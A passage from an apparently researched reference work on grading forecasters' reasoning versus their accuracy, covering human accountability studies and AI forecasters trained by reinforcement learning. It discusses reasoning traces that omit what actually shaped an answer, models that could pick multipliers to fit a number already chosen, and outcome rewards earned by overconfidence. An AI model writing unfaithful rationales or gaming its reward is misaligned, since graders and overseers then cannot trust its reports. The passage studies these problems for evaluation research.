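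One of the paper's case studies replaces the evidence instead. Solar output had peaked at around 2,500 megawatts for three days when the weather report forecast cloud and showers. The system predicted a peak of 1,144 megawatts, and the actual peak was 1,090. When an uninformative text replaced the weather report, the system predicted 2,414, so the report clearly affected its prediction. Another version, trained without reasoning traces, also lowered its forecast to 820 after reading the report. Reasoning may have helped the first version judge the size of the drop, but the system could respond to the weather without writing out any reasoning.

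*TimeOmni-o1* also reports that the judge gave lower ratings to traces that led to wrong answers, and treats this as evidence that the answers depended on the traces. This evidence is less convincing because hard questions could produce both wrong answers and weak explanations, even if the model wrote every explanation after choosing its answer.

### How forecasters compare with other reasoning models

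Researchers have run similar tests on general-purpose models since about 2023. Early experiments showed that a suggested answer in the prompt could sway a model without appearing in its explanation. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted hints in exam questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%.

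*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and a model's training method predicted this share better than its size did. The figures also depend on the method used to classify traces. When Young earlier applied three such methods to the same 10,276 cases, the resulting rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

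A keyword search of Young's data found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. If forecasting systems behave similarly, a grader who reads only the rationale could miss influences that appear in the trace.

A forecaster is supposed to use the news it receives, whereas a model in these tests should often ignore the planted hint. This difference might make forecasters more open about their evidence, but Young cites a result that suggests otherwise. On logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model may not mention useful evidence because nothing about it seems to need comment.

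How much a trace matters also depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes and forced answers to track when two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, settled on an answer, and compared this with when another model could infer the answer from the trace. On exam questions that mostly require recall, the models had often settled on an answer long before the trace revealed it, but on hard science questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal answer and its trace developed together. GPT-OSS 120B showed a smaller difference between the two kinds of question.

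The forced answers from Eternis-Forecaster 32B look more like the recall results, which is a little surprising because a model can't recall the outcome of an event that hasn't happened. Perhaps the model mostly picks a likely answer out of the articles. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right on 86–94% of questions when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and on only about 30% when they didn't. Answers might depend more on the written reasoning when a question requires combining many pieces of evidence into a probability.

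### Building the probability from listed parts

Instead of testing afterwards whether the reasoning produced the number, a developer can require the system to calculate the number from stated parts. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, do this with a system called AuditForecast. It starts with a base probability, usually from a simple quantitative model, and lists factors that this model leaves out. Each factor gets a multiplier, which is above 1 if it favours Yes and below 1 if it favours No. The system then calculates

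final odds = base odds × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × …

where the odds are p / (1 − p).

Suppose a share costs $100 and the question is whether it will be above $105 in two weeks. If its price typically varies by 30% a year, a standard model of share prices gives a base probability of about 21%, or odds of 0.266. The system finds two more factors. A ceasefire has improved the mood of the market, with a multiplier of 1.5, and a competitor has cut its prices, with a multiplier of 0.8. The final odds are

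0.266 × 1.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.319,

which is a probability of about 24%.

Multiplying is only valid if the factors are independent, given the outcome. If the system also listed a fall in the oil price caused by the same ceasefire, with another multiplier of 1.5, the forecast would rise to 32% because it would count the same news twice. AuditForecast therefore checks for factors that share a cause and for factors that the base probability already includes.

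The method seems to work well. With GPT-5.4, it had an average Brier score of 0.1225 on Polymarket questions, compared with 0.1342 for an ordinary search agent using the same model and 0.1494 for market prices at the time of the forecasts. It also beat both on Kalshi, another prediction market, scoring 0.0870 against 0.1028 for the search agent and 0.1060 for market prices. But the versions built on two other models did worse than the market there.

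Much of this accuracy comes from the base probability. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.0980, and adding the factors improved this to 0.0938. When Cao and colleagues let the model combine the factors in prose instead of multiplying them, the Brier score rose from 0.0764 to 0.0815, but this test covered only 37 events, too few to establish a difference that small.

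AuditForecast guarantees the arithmetic. A reader can see that the listed parts produce 24%, and can replace the 1.5 with 1.2 to see how much that multiplier affects the forecast. But the format doesn't guarantee that the model had a good reason for choosing 1.5, or that the reason it gives is the real one. If the model had already settled on 40%, it could reach that figure from the same base with multipliers of 1.6 and 1.57, and the report would look just as orderly.

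The base probability also depends on choices. For questions about share prices, 91.8% of AuditForecast's forecasts used the same type of model, but their estimates of price volatility came from different sources. In the example above, assuming volatility of 40% a year instead of 30% would raise the base probability from 21% to 27%, a larger change than the two listed factors made.

Cao and colleagues had a language model review the factors for share-price questions after the outcomes were known. It judged 73% of the multipliers to be in the right direction and 66% to be about the right size. Mistakes in size were mostly overstatements. The model based its judgments on what had happened to the market, so hindsight may have biased these figures.

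The review also found information that the system had retrieved but not listed. A ceasefire involving Iran was a major cause of a market rally and often appeared in the system's search summaries, but only about half of the forecasts made during the rally listed it as a factor. In the other half, the ceasefire might have had no effect, or it might have influenced the size of another multiplier. Readers can't tell which from the report alone.

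A removal test could help show whether the stated reasoning produced the forecast. Suppose a model assigns a multiplier to each piece of evidence it lists, including news about a ceasefire. If a grader deletes that news and reruns the forecast, its multiplier should disappear and the unrelated ones should stay about the same. If the other multipliers change to bring the forecast back to the original number, the model was probably choosing them to fit. If the original forecast never listed the ceasefire, a change in any multiplier after the deletion would suggest that the news had an unreported influence. This test would be more precise than comparing the wording of two traces because the grader would know which number should change.

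### When an unfaithful rationale is still useful

Graders can care too much about faithfulness. Suppose the system copied 20% from a prediction market and wrote its argument about the coalition afterwards. The budget deal is still real, and the polls still give the parties a reason to avoid an election. A reader who checks these facts and finds the argument sound still learns something about the government. Scientists likewise judge a proof without asking whether its author first guessed the result.

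AI systems can do some of this checking. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks an agent's reasoning step by step for faults such as missing assumptions, circular arguments and conclusions that the available evidence doesn't support, then repairs the faulty steps before the agent acts. The paper calls reasoning "faithful" when the evidence supports each step, which is closer to what this reference calls sound and well evidenced. Reasoning could therefore pass all the checks without having produced the answer.

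Unlike a proof, an argument about politics rarely leads to one exact probability. The deal and the polls make 20% reasonable, but they could also support 15% or 30%. The reader has to trust the system's choice among them, so it matters whether the number came from the argument, a market price or something else the system read. A writer who already has the number can also leave out evidence against it. Checking each stated fact won't reveal an omission, so the reader would have to do some independent research.

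An unfaithful rationale is also a poor guide to when the forecast should change. If the rationale attributes the forecast to the deal, a reader will expect the probability to rise when the deal collapses, but a system that was copying the market will change its forecast only when the price moves. The argument may still help someone decide what news to watch, but it describes the political situation rather than the system's behaviour.

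Whether the stated reasoning produced the forecast matters most to someone grading the forecaster. If the system writes good arguments for numbers it gets elsewhere, a high process score reflects its skill at writing arguments. That skill may be valuable, but it gives little reason to trust the system's next forecast on a question with no market price to copy.

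## What people do when their process is graded

A forecaster who knows how she will be graded may change how she works. If the grade covers her reasoning, she might check more base rates and search harder for evidence against her view, or she might only write longer explanations. Psychologists study such effects in research on accountability. They distinguish *outcome accountability*, in which people answer for their results, from *process accountability*, in which people answer for how they reached them.

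### The case for grading the process

Early experiments mostly seemed to favour process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews studies in which people who had to explain their methods searched for information more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities and put less money into failing projects. The usual explanation is that answering for results is stressful and gives people no guidance on how to get them, whereas people who answer for their methods needn't fear blame for bad luck and can concentrate on reasoning in a way they could defend.

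Patil and colleagues doubt that these results apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, people in the process group didn't know what the grader regarded as good reasoning. This probably helped them, because someone who can't guess what the grader wants has to consider several points of view. But employers usually publish their guidelines, which employees can follow without much thought. The experimenters may also have seemed friendlier to the process group, who typically expected an interview about their thinking, than to the outcome group, who in some studies were offered only a bonus.

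The tasks were also unlike forecasting. Most experiments lasted a single session, and the experimenters knew the right answers and which methods would reliably lead to them. A forecaster can use a good method and still wrongly predict whether a coup will happen, and she may need months to find out which methods work.

Some of the laboratory findings themselves look weak. The finding about failing projects comes from a 1992 experiment, and FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, another entry in its atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it. That attempt failed, though it followed the original procedure closely. After it failed, the researchers ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability.

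The advantage of process accountability also seems to depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which people made predictions from several cues. Process accountability improved their judgment when each cue counted separately, but the advantage didn't extend to tasks where the meaning of one cue depended on another. Political questions are often like this. For example, a general's threat means more if the army is loyal to him. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen tested both kinds of task in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* and found no effect on accuracy or strategy.

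### A ten-month experiment

The Good Judgment Project ran a much more realistic test in the last season of the ACE tournament, from August 2014 to June 2015. It recruited 1,850 people, about two thirds of whom worked in teams, and asked them 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by the end of 2014. Everyone took a 90-minute course on the CHAMPS KNOW checklist. The project then randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of grading.

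The outcome group had to forecast as accurately as possible, using any method. The process group would be scored on the quality of its forecasting process, and the project told that group's members that bad luck on a question couldn't hurt them. For the hybrid group, process and accuracy counted equally.

The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it came from behaviour, and the researchers chose what to count by looking for habits that had gone with accuracy in the first three seasons. For people working alone, they settled on four:

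- the average number of forecasts per question
- the average number of links in a rationale
- clicks on news stories within the platform
- the number of "key comments", the rationales that a forecaster put forward as her best

The researchers took the logarithm of each count, so going from one forecast per question to two added as much to the score as going from two to four. They gave the four counts equal weight and rescaled the total so that the lowest scorer got 0 and the highest got 50. Forecasters knew roughly how the scoring worked but not which habits counted toward it.

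The other half came from fellow forecasters' ratings of the key comments. Karvetski and colleagues later compared these same ratings with their markers. The project corrected for harsh and lenient raters and turned the averages into a score from 0 to 50.

Process forecasters received a score every month. For the first three months, it covered only their behaviour, and they saw examples of highly rated comments instead of their own ratings. The project's sample feedback letter was also confusing. It said that the quality of their key comments mattered more than the quantity, although the number of comments was one of the four counts. It also said, at the start, that the project would judge them on accuracy. That is probably a slip, but if the letters went out in that form, some people may have been unsure what they were working for.

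### Accuracy under each kind of grading

The researchers averaged all the forecasts within each group and scored the average every day. They used the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, so halving the figures gives the scale used elsewhere in this reference. The last column shows how often a reader changed her forecast after reading one of the group's key comments.

| | Brier score of the averaged forecasts (0–2) | Readings that changed a forecast |
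|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | .28 | 8.2% |
| **Hybrid** | .30 | 9.9% |
| **Process** | .33 | 10.6% |

The process group was significantly less accurate than the outcome and hybrid groups. The researchers had expected process grading to help at first, when people need guidance, and outcome grading to work better in the long run. Individuals in the process and outcome groups were instead about equally accurate on early questions, though the outcome group was more accurate on later ones, as expected. The hybrid group's individual forecasts were about as accurate as the outcome group's throughout.

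For individuals, the overall gap between process and outcome was only 0.018, apparently on the same 0-to-2 scale, or about 0.009 on the usual one. That is close to the difference between forecasters A and B in the section on outcome scores, who gave 70% and 80% to an event with a true chance of 70%. The gap wasn't significant on a second measure of accuracy.

The gap between the averaged forecasts was so much larger, at about 0.05, which is a little odd. One possible reason is that the outcome group's members disagreed more with one another. If two people give 60% and 80% to an event that happens, they score 0.16 and 0.04 on the usual scale, an average of 0.10, but their averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The improvement always equals the variance of the forecasts, so a crowd gains more from averaging when its members differ more.

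If so, grading everyone against the same checklist may have made them think more alike. This is a guess, since the individual and averaged scores also differ in how they treat the days before a person's first forecast. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) distinguishes two errors people make when conditions change: sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. A process grade based on a checklist would presumably encourage the first.

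Dropouts could also have affected the comparison. Among people who worked alone, 86% of the outcome group stayed to the end, compared with 78% of the process group. If the people who left were the least committed, those who remained in the process group were slightly more committed on average, and the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

The project also compared forecasters with and without accountability on a separate platform with easier entry requirements. People who received no scores or feedback had an average Brier score of .41, compared with .28 for a group graded on outcomes. The researchers infer that outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability did.

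The .41 is at best weak evidence that any kind of grading beats none. The researchers describe random assignment on this platform at one point, but later caution that people were not randomly assigned to the no-accountability group. That group also had no training, though the researchers argue that training can't explain the gap, because outcome-graded forecasters did equally well with it (.28) and without it (.27).

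### Better explanations from less accurate forecasters

Readers rated explanations higher when the process was graded. On the five-point scale, comments from the process group scored 0.17 higher than those from the outcome group, and comments from the hybrid group scored 0.14 higher. People whose process was graded wrote longer comments and reported using more of the checklist's concepts, and most of the difference in ratings disappeared once the researchers controlled for these two factors.

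Readers were also more likely to act on these comments. In one example from the project, a forecaster gave a 15% chance to a no-fly zone over Syria, explaining that the United States would have to destroy the country's air defences or get its government's cooperation, at a cost of about $1 billion a month. A reader rated the comment 4 and lowered her own forecast from 30% to 15%, and the no-fly zone was never imposed.

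When readers changed their forecasts, the new forecasts were more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group the writer belonged to. The average improvement was also about the same for both groups. So for every 1,000 readings, comments from the process group led to about 90 improved forecasts, compared with about 70 for comments from the outcome group.

The 85% is less impressive than it sounds. If most questions resolve No, and readers tend to lower their forecasts as deadlines approach, most changes will be improvements with or without a good comment. A fairer test would compare these changes with those of similar readers who saw no comment. But the difference between the groups still counts in favour of process grading. An organisation whose analysts inform other people might accept slightly worse forecasts in return for explanations that more readers use.

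The most persuasive group was also the least accurate, so a manager who used the forecasters' comments to choose among the three groups would have ranked them in the wrong order. Within the groups, however, better-rated writers tended to be more accurate, which fits the findings in the section on human ratings.

### Whether people were just ticking boxes

An obvious explanation for the process group's results is empty compliance, since people who want a good process score can mention a comparison class without letting it affect their forecast. The project has some evidence on this. Forecasters could tick which of the ten CHAMPS KNOW concepts they had used, and they ticked an average of 1.6 per explanation.

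Forecasters who ticked more concepts were more accurate, by 0.04 standard deviations per extra concept. This relationship was about equally strong in all three groups, which suggests the process group wasn't ticking boxes thoughtlessly, since that should have weakened it there. But process forecasters were about 0.1 standard deviations less accurate than outcome forecasters who reported using the checklist equally often. To make up the difference at that rate, they would have needed to use two or three more concepts in every explanation.

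That calculation assumes that using a concept causes better forecasts, which is as doubtful here as it was for the EQMs. Teaching forecasters the checklist made no significant difference to accuracy that season, although the project's earlier experiments found that training improved it. If the checklist was adding little by then, rewarding people for using it couldn't have added much either.

Feedback seems to deserve more attention than compliance. The outcome and hybrid groups received Brier scores about three times a month. The process group learned how questions had resolved, but didn't get its full Brier scores until the season was over. A forecaster who keeps seeing bad scores on her 90% forecasts has a reason to become less confident, while a process forecaster had to work out from the resolutions that her forecasts were doing badly. The two groups with regular scores did about equally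 well and the group without them did worse, as one would expect if feedback mattered more than the grade. A difference in feedback would also explain why the gap grew over the season. The experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of grading, because no group received regular Brier scores while being graded only on its process.

The process score was another weak point. Half of it counted activity. Frequent updaters tend to be more accurate, but a forecaster who updates more to please a grader may just be reacting to noise. The same goes for clicking on news stories. Process forecasters didn't know exactly which habits counted, so they couldn't have targeted them precisely, but this also made the score hard to learn from. The researchers suggest that detailed feedback on each part of the checklist might have helped.

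They tried only one version of process grading, and acknowledge that its guidelines could have been too vague, too burdensome or wrong for the task. The experiment is good evidence that this score was worse for accuracy than Brier scores on questions that resolved within months. It is much weaker evidence about grading whether the reasons support the forecast, which nobody tested. Neither group could get regular Brier scores on questions that won't resolve for decades.

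### Later evidence

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments, including the tournament, and found no significant overall difference in performance between outcome and process accountability. Performance was 0.48 standard deviations higher under outcome accountability in the six experiments with more complex tasks, and 0.96 higher under process accountability in the three with simpler tasks.

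This fits the tournament result and the earlier finding about cues, but it doesn't independently support either, since both are among the nine. Results also varied greatly within the complex and simple groups, so complexity can't be the whole explanation. Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated the tasks' complexity, and they gave forecasting world politics the same score as predicting the popularity of a type of phone.

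The paper's list of experiments also gives one computer simulation the same group sizes as the tournament, 207 and 215, although an earlier round of the simulation had only 44 and 46 people. That looks like a copying error. If the analysis used those figures, it gave the simulation far too much weight.

Accountability of any kind may not help much on very unpredictable tasks. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that holding people accountable generally didn't improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made it worse, though some types of accountability did help in some settings. These results are another reason not to rely on the tournament's .41.

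The reason for the outcome group's success is also unsettled. The project's researchers had argued that people who answer for results are freer to experiment with new methods. But other research has found that process accountability increases exploration and outcome accountability reduces it. If that holds for forecasters too, the outcome group probably won because it had better feedback or stuck with methods that worked.

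### What analysts do to protect themselves

Employees have more at stake than volunteers in a tournament. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe the choice facing an intelligence agency with a simple model from economics:

pay = salary + bonus rate × (effort + luck)

Under pure process accountability, the bonus rate for accurate forecasts is zero, so luck doesn't affect an analyst's pay. The more forecasts depend on luck, the more a cautious analyst will prefer this arrangement. But an agency can't observe useful effort directly, so it has to grade something else, and analysts can manipulate any measure it chooses.

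Forecasters can manipulate outcome scores by forecasting more easy questions, or by arguing that a wrong forecast was almost right. Managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only when earnings rose, so they made earnings grow steadily by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. Process scores may lead analysts to focus on looking rigorous and reviewers to go easy on each other.

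Tetlock and Mellers point out that whether people prefer to grade process or outcomes often depends on whom they trust. Critics of big companies want hiring figures rather than assurances about fair procedures, and critics of state schools want test results. If an agency switches to outcome scores, its analysts may therefore think it doesn't trust them, even if it only wants to find out what works.

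*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, by the same researchers, describes a different problem called "accountability ping-pong". Critics blamed US agencies for missing the attacks of September 2001 and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that didn't exist. An agency that has just missed a threat starts issuing warnings on weaker evidence. This leads to false alarms, and after enough criticism for those, the agency demands stronger evidence again.

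Neither change makes the agency better at telling real threats from false ones. If its analysts put the chance of a coup at 40%, moving the threshold for warnings can change whether the agency issues one, but it doesn't make the forecast any better or worse. Grading the probabilities would expose this, because moving the threshold doesn't improve a Brier score. Analysts who expect blame either way have good reason to avoid probabilities and write that a coup "could" happen, which nobody can score.

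Tetlock and Mellers suggested that the agencies check whether analysts whose managers rate their process highly later make more accurate forecasts. They thought the agencies might hold the world's largest collection of data for such a test. They also warned that managers may give better ratings to analysts who agree with them.

Managers may also show outcome bias when they grade the process. Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, repeated an earlier experiment on auditors, who are supposed to question a company's figures even though the figures may be right. Evaluators rewarded junior staff for an appropriate level of scepticism if it uncovered a misstatement, but penalised them if there was none to find. The researchers tried to reduce this effect but failed.

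Junior auditors graded this way have a reason to ask fewer questions, even if their firm's guidelines are to ask more. An analyst who investigates an unlikely threat is in the same position. An employer can avoid the problem the way the tournament did, by grading each forecast before its outcome is known.

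## Training AI forecasters on grades of their reasoning

Human forecasters can ignore a grade they don't respect, whereas each grade given to a language model in training changes the model. Developers apply these grades through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high score, called the reward. The reward can be an outcome score, a process score or a mixture of the two.

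### How a grade changes a model

Suppose a model answers the earlier question about the coalition government three times, and puts the chance that the government falls at 20%, 30% and 60%. The reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, so higher is better. A popular algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the three attempts' average reward from each attempt's reward. Training then makes the text of an attempt more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. The last column of the table gives the average result if 20% is the right probability.

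| Forecast | The government falls | The government survives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | −0.21 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| **30%** | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| **60%** | +0.27 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

If the government falls, training favours the 60% attempt, although 20% was the best forecast. Over many such questions, the 20% attempt scores best on average, but it beats the 30% attempt by only 0.01, so the model needs a lot of questions to learn the difference.

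The adjustment also applies to the whole reasoning trace. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Future-as-Label* as a way to give credit to a long chain of reasoning when feedback comes only at the end. But if the attempt that forecast 60% misread a poll and the government falls anyway, training reinforces the misreading along with the rest of the trace.

Standard GRPO has a further step that causes trouble for forecasters. It divides each result by the spread (standard deviation) of the group's rewards, which is about 0.20 in the example if the government falls and 0.14 if it survives. This makes survival count for more than it should. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive a formula for the probability that the model then learns to report. For attempts spread out like these three, it gives

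(0.2 / 0.20) / (0.2 / 0.20 + 0.8 / 0.14) ≈ 15%

instead of 20%. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, saw a much larger effect in practice. Without other safeguards, the standard version put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for a version that skipped the division.

### Rewarding outcomes alone

The 2025 paper by Turtel and colleagues is an early demonstration that outcome rewards can work. They trained a fairly small model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 written by a language model, with news headlines for context. On 1,265 later questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.215, and the trained model scored 0.190 when the researchers combined seven of its forecasts. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202, and the market scored 0.151.

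Besides scoring outcomes, the researchers subtracted points for nonsense and for missing explanations to stop the model from producing gibberish. Their scorer could also add a bonus for the quality of an explanation. The paper doesn't separate the effect of this bonus from the rest.

Later work has moved closer to a pure outcome reward. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used the log score to train a 32-billion-parameter model, and its Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, but without this training, scored 0.211. Ye and colleagues trained a model to search for its own evidence and forecast each event on several dates, so one outcome could grade several forecasts. Its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Their questions can have many possible answers and they add up the errors over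 all of them, so these scores aren't comparable with the others. Ye and colleagues also added a reward for format, but it is zero for any valid answer, so a model can't increase it by changing a valid forecast or writing a more attractive explanation.

The main difficulty is noise in the outcomes. Levy (2026) measured its effect in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treating each answer as a probability. One model was trained on random outcomes instead of the true answers. If the answer was 40, it saw 100 with a 40% chance and 0 otherwise, much as a forecaster sees only what happened. After 512 problems, a small model trained on the true answers got about 75% right. The model trained on random outcomes got about 65%, slightly worse than the 67.5% of a model rewarded only for answering in the right format.

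In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that the experiment used the standard GRPO division and that this weakens the outcome-based results. The experiment was also very small. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 new questions a day and updates the model as they resolve, so a shortage of questions may not limit training for long.

Levy's own solution was to use market prices as the target instead of outcomes. A model can learn far more about the right forecast from a price of 20% than from the fact that a government survived. But a model trained only to match prices isn't rewarded for doing better than the market, and it can't train on questions that have no market.

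### What the supply-chain model learned

In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) report some evidence that a model can learn to reason better even if nobody grades its reasoning. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to forecast whether an index of supply disruptions for a country or product would jump in the next month, meaning rise by more than one standard deviation of its usual monthly changes. The model received recent news and the current value of the index, and its reward was the log score.

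The researchers trained it on 4,972 questions and tested it on 452 from the following four months. The historical baseline in the table is a constant forecast of 14.9%, the share of training questions that resolved Yes.

| | Brier score | Jumps among the top tenth of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained model** | 0.0791 | 34.8% |
| **Historical baseline** | 0.0952 | – |
| **GPT-5** | 0.1203 | 8.7% |
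| **Untrained model** | 0.1433 | 13.0% |

GPT-5 and the untrained model did worse than a forecaster who gave every question the same probability. About three quarters of the improvement from training could therefore have come from learning how rare jumps are, without reading any news. The last column shows that the trained model learned more than that. Of the 46 or so questions to which it gave the highest probabilities, about 16 resolved Yes, compared with 6 for the untrained model. But all the test questions came from the same four months, so their outcomes were probably related.

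The traces also changed. Another language model checked each one for six habits, marking a habit as present only if the text clearly showed it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Refers to a base rate** | 9% | 50% |
| **Uses an explicit forecasting model** | 25% | 96% |
| **Treats the index as a random process** | 48% | 100% |
| **Revises an intermediate estimate** | 33% | 100% |
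| **Links evidence to the outcome** | 67% | 70% |
| **Combines several factors into a probability** | 94% | 100% |

No one had asked for these habits or rewarded them directly, so the increases are more interesting than the rise in markers among trained human forecasters, whose course had taught the habits. It is also sensible for a model to calculate the chance of a large jump from the usual size of monthly changes.

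But the evaluator checked whether the model used a habit, not whether it used the habit correctly. The paper prints the model's reasoning about one product (waste and residues) before and after training. Before training, the model writes that a large rise seems unlikely and gives a probability of 20%. After training, it calculates 35% if last month's rise continues and 16% if there is no trend, considers the news, and chooses 30%. Both calculations are right, but the forecast depends on how much weight each deserves, and the model gives little reason for choosing 30%.

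The study also doesn't test whether the new habits made the forecasts more accurate. Training adjusted the written reasoning and the probability together, so the model may have learned better probabilities and a more statistical style separately. Its good results came from a narrow task where the same kind of question came up every month. Turtel and colleagues work for Lightning Rod Labs, which developed the training method, so an independent replication would be useful.

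The smallest change was in how the rationales linked evidence to the outcome, which is what a reader would most want from a rationale about politics. Perhaps the news was of little use in this task. A model trained on elections or wars might learn to reason differently.

### The case for grading the reasoning too

In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that rewards based only on outcomes are too easy for a forecasting model to earn. The model can move its probability towards 0% or 100% and get a higher reward whenever it happens to be on the right side, even if its research doesn't support such confidence. They call this the "simple reward structure problem" and contrast it with mathematics, where a model can hardly reach the right answer without sound steps.

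A proper scoring rule should discourage this over many questions. It is a greater concern when a model sees few questions of each kind, or sees the same questions repeatedly and learns their outcomes. The 2025 training run avoided repetition by using each question only once. But a well-calibrated model can still earn its reward when its reasoning trace had no effect on its forecast.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose adding a reward for reasoning. A language model would judge whether the reasoning is appropriate, and developers could make the judge more reliable by training it on experts' choices between pairs of rationales. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues object that such a judge only re-examines information the forecaster already had, so the judge's biases can pass to the forecaster. An outcome adds new information. This is a good argument for keeping outcomes in the reward,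 but a judge could still help by catching a contradiction that the forecaster overlooked in its own notes.

Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, made a more general argument earlier in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They argue for building AI systems out of steps that people can understand and check, instead of training them end to end for good results. They think such systems could help with long-range forecasts and policy decisions, where outcomes come too late to train on. They also consider this approach safer, because a powerful system trained for results may produce good-looking ones in ways its developers never intended, and the results alone won't reveal this.

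Stuhlmüller and Byun recommend something stricter than grading a trace. In the systems they recommend, each step's output is the next step's input, so the written steps produce the answer. AuditForecast's list of multipliers works partly in this way. A judge who grades an ordinary trace can't be sure that the written steps produced the answer. Both approaches require someone to know what a good step looks like, and a system limited to steps that people approve of may miss better methods that only outcomes would reveal.

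### Why step-by-step grading worked in mathematics

The best evidence for process supervision comes from mathematics. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in solutions to math problems and used them to train a model to grade steps. They then used this grader to choose among many attempted solutions to each problem. The chosen solution was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained only on final answers. They did not use the grades to retrain the model that wrote the solutions, so that model could not learn what earned high grades.

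*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes two cheaper sources of such grades. One is an automated judge. The other, from the Math-Shepherd method, has a model continue from a given step several times and measures how often it reaches the correct answer. If six of eight continuations from one step are right, but only one of eight from the next step is, that next step probably contains a mistake.

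This works because a mathematics problem has a fixed answer, and a step such as "so x = 4" is already right or wrong when it is written. The same method would give unreliable grades on the coalition question. Suppose a trace includes the false claim that governments never fall over budgets. Its continuations will mostly put the chance of a collapse near 0%, and if the government survives, those forecasts will score well. The method would then grade the false step as a good one. Generating more continuations doesn't help, because there is still only one outcome to compare them with.

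A grader can check some steps in a forecast straight away, such as the arithmetic, whether a poll exists, and whether a vote is on 25 November. But if the model writes that the budget deal lowers the chance of a collapse from 35% to 20%, the grader has no answer key to show whether the reduction should have been 15 points or 5, and the outcome won't settle it either. In their survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) make the same point about intermediate steps and warn that rewarding a model for matching a single outcome can teach it to rationalize what happened.

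### A forecaster trained on a rubric

Until recently, there was hardly any evidence on whether rewarding a forecaster's reasoning would make its forecasts more accurate. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried this with a reward that never uses the outcome. Their agent researches in segments. At the end of each segment, it summarizes its evidence and current probabilities, then starts the next from that summary instead of the full record.

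A judge model scores each segment on the agent's searches, evidence, inference, probabilities and summary. Each of these five areas has three criteria worth 0, 1 or 2 points, so the maximum is 30. A segment with 21 points gets a reward of 0.7. If the judge finds a serious fault, such as an invented fact or an impossible probability, the reward is −1 however good the rest is.

Before this stage, the researchers had trained the model on examples to teach it to use the segments. The table compares that version with two that they then trained on the rubric, each with a different algorithm.

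| | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| **Before rubric training** | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| **After, with GRPO** | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| **After, with PPO** | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| **Market** | – | 0.134 |

This is encouraging for process grading, because both versions improved on both sets of questions even though the judge didn't know the outcomes. But the main results can't show whether grading reasoning works better than grading outcomes, because they don't include a version of the same model trained on outcomes. They therefore don't necessarily contradict the Good Judgment Project's experiment, in which grading people on their process made them less accurate than grading them on outcomes.

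The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The test sets are small, and with the same rubric, one algorithm improved the ForecastBench score by 0.041 and the other by 0.016. On Polymarket, the Brier scores improved, but the model favoured the right side on 77.0% of questions, down from 77.8%. Training with the rubric may therefore have improved the model's confidence levels more than its ability to pick the right outcome.

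Chai and colleagues also examined 150 attempts at 30 live questions by leading models. Attempts with reasoning errors favoured the right outcome about as often as those without. The researchers take this as evidence that bad reasoning can't be detected from outcomes, but the result could equally mean that many of the listed errors don't matter much. With only 30 questions, and a measure that scores 55% and 95% forecasts the same, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

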